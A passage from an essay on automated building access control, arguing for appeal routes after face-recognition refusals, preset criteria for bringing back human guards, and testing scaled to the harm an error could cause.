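Employees and visitors also need a way to appeal, whether they are refused at an ordinary door or by a robot. That includes getting in after a refusal, but anyone the system refuses every week also needs a person who can find out why, take a new photograph, or let them use another method without penalty.

The site should decide in advance which results would lead it to reinstate the guard, such as a doubling of false refusals or one successful staged entry. Managers will find it hard to judge this fairly once they have cut the guard's salary from the budget.

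### Whether ordinary buildings can afford this

A dental practice cannot stage 299 mask attacks or hire specialists for ten days. If every building had to meet the testing standards of an ammunition store, most would keep their old locks, some of which are less secure than the systems that would replace them. A card reader admits anyone who holds the card, so adding even a mediocre face check would make the practice safer. Requiring thorough tests of the new system but none of the old one could therefore leave people less secure.

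That is a good argument against uniform rules, but a much weaker one against testing. Many checks cost almost nothing. The practice can switch off the power, hold up a photograph on a phone and count refusals for a week. Suppliers can pay for the expensive tests once and share the results with thousands of customers, if they publish the numbers along with the certificate.

Scrutiny can then be proportional to the harm an error would cause. If a face recognition system at an office wrongly admits someone, the company may lose a laptop, and if it wrongly refuses an employee, she can tap her card instead. A single false acceptance could do more harm at a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens, so the laboratory needs tests with realistic masks and a guard who stays until the results are in.

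The stakes depend on what people do with the software's output as well as on the kind of building. If a false alarm from an ordinary school's gun detector can bring armed police to a teenager holding a packet of crisps, the school needs stronger evidence than an office with a face reader at every door does.
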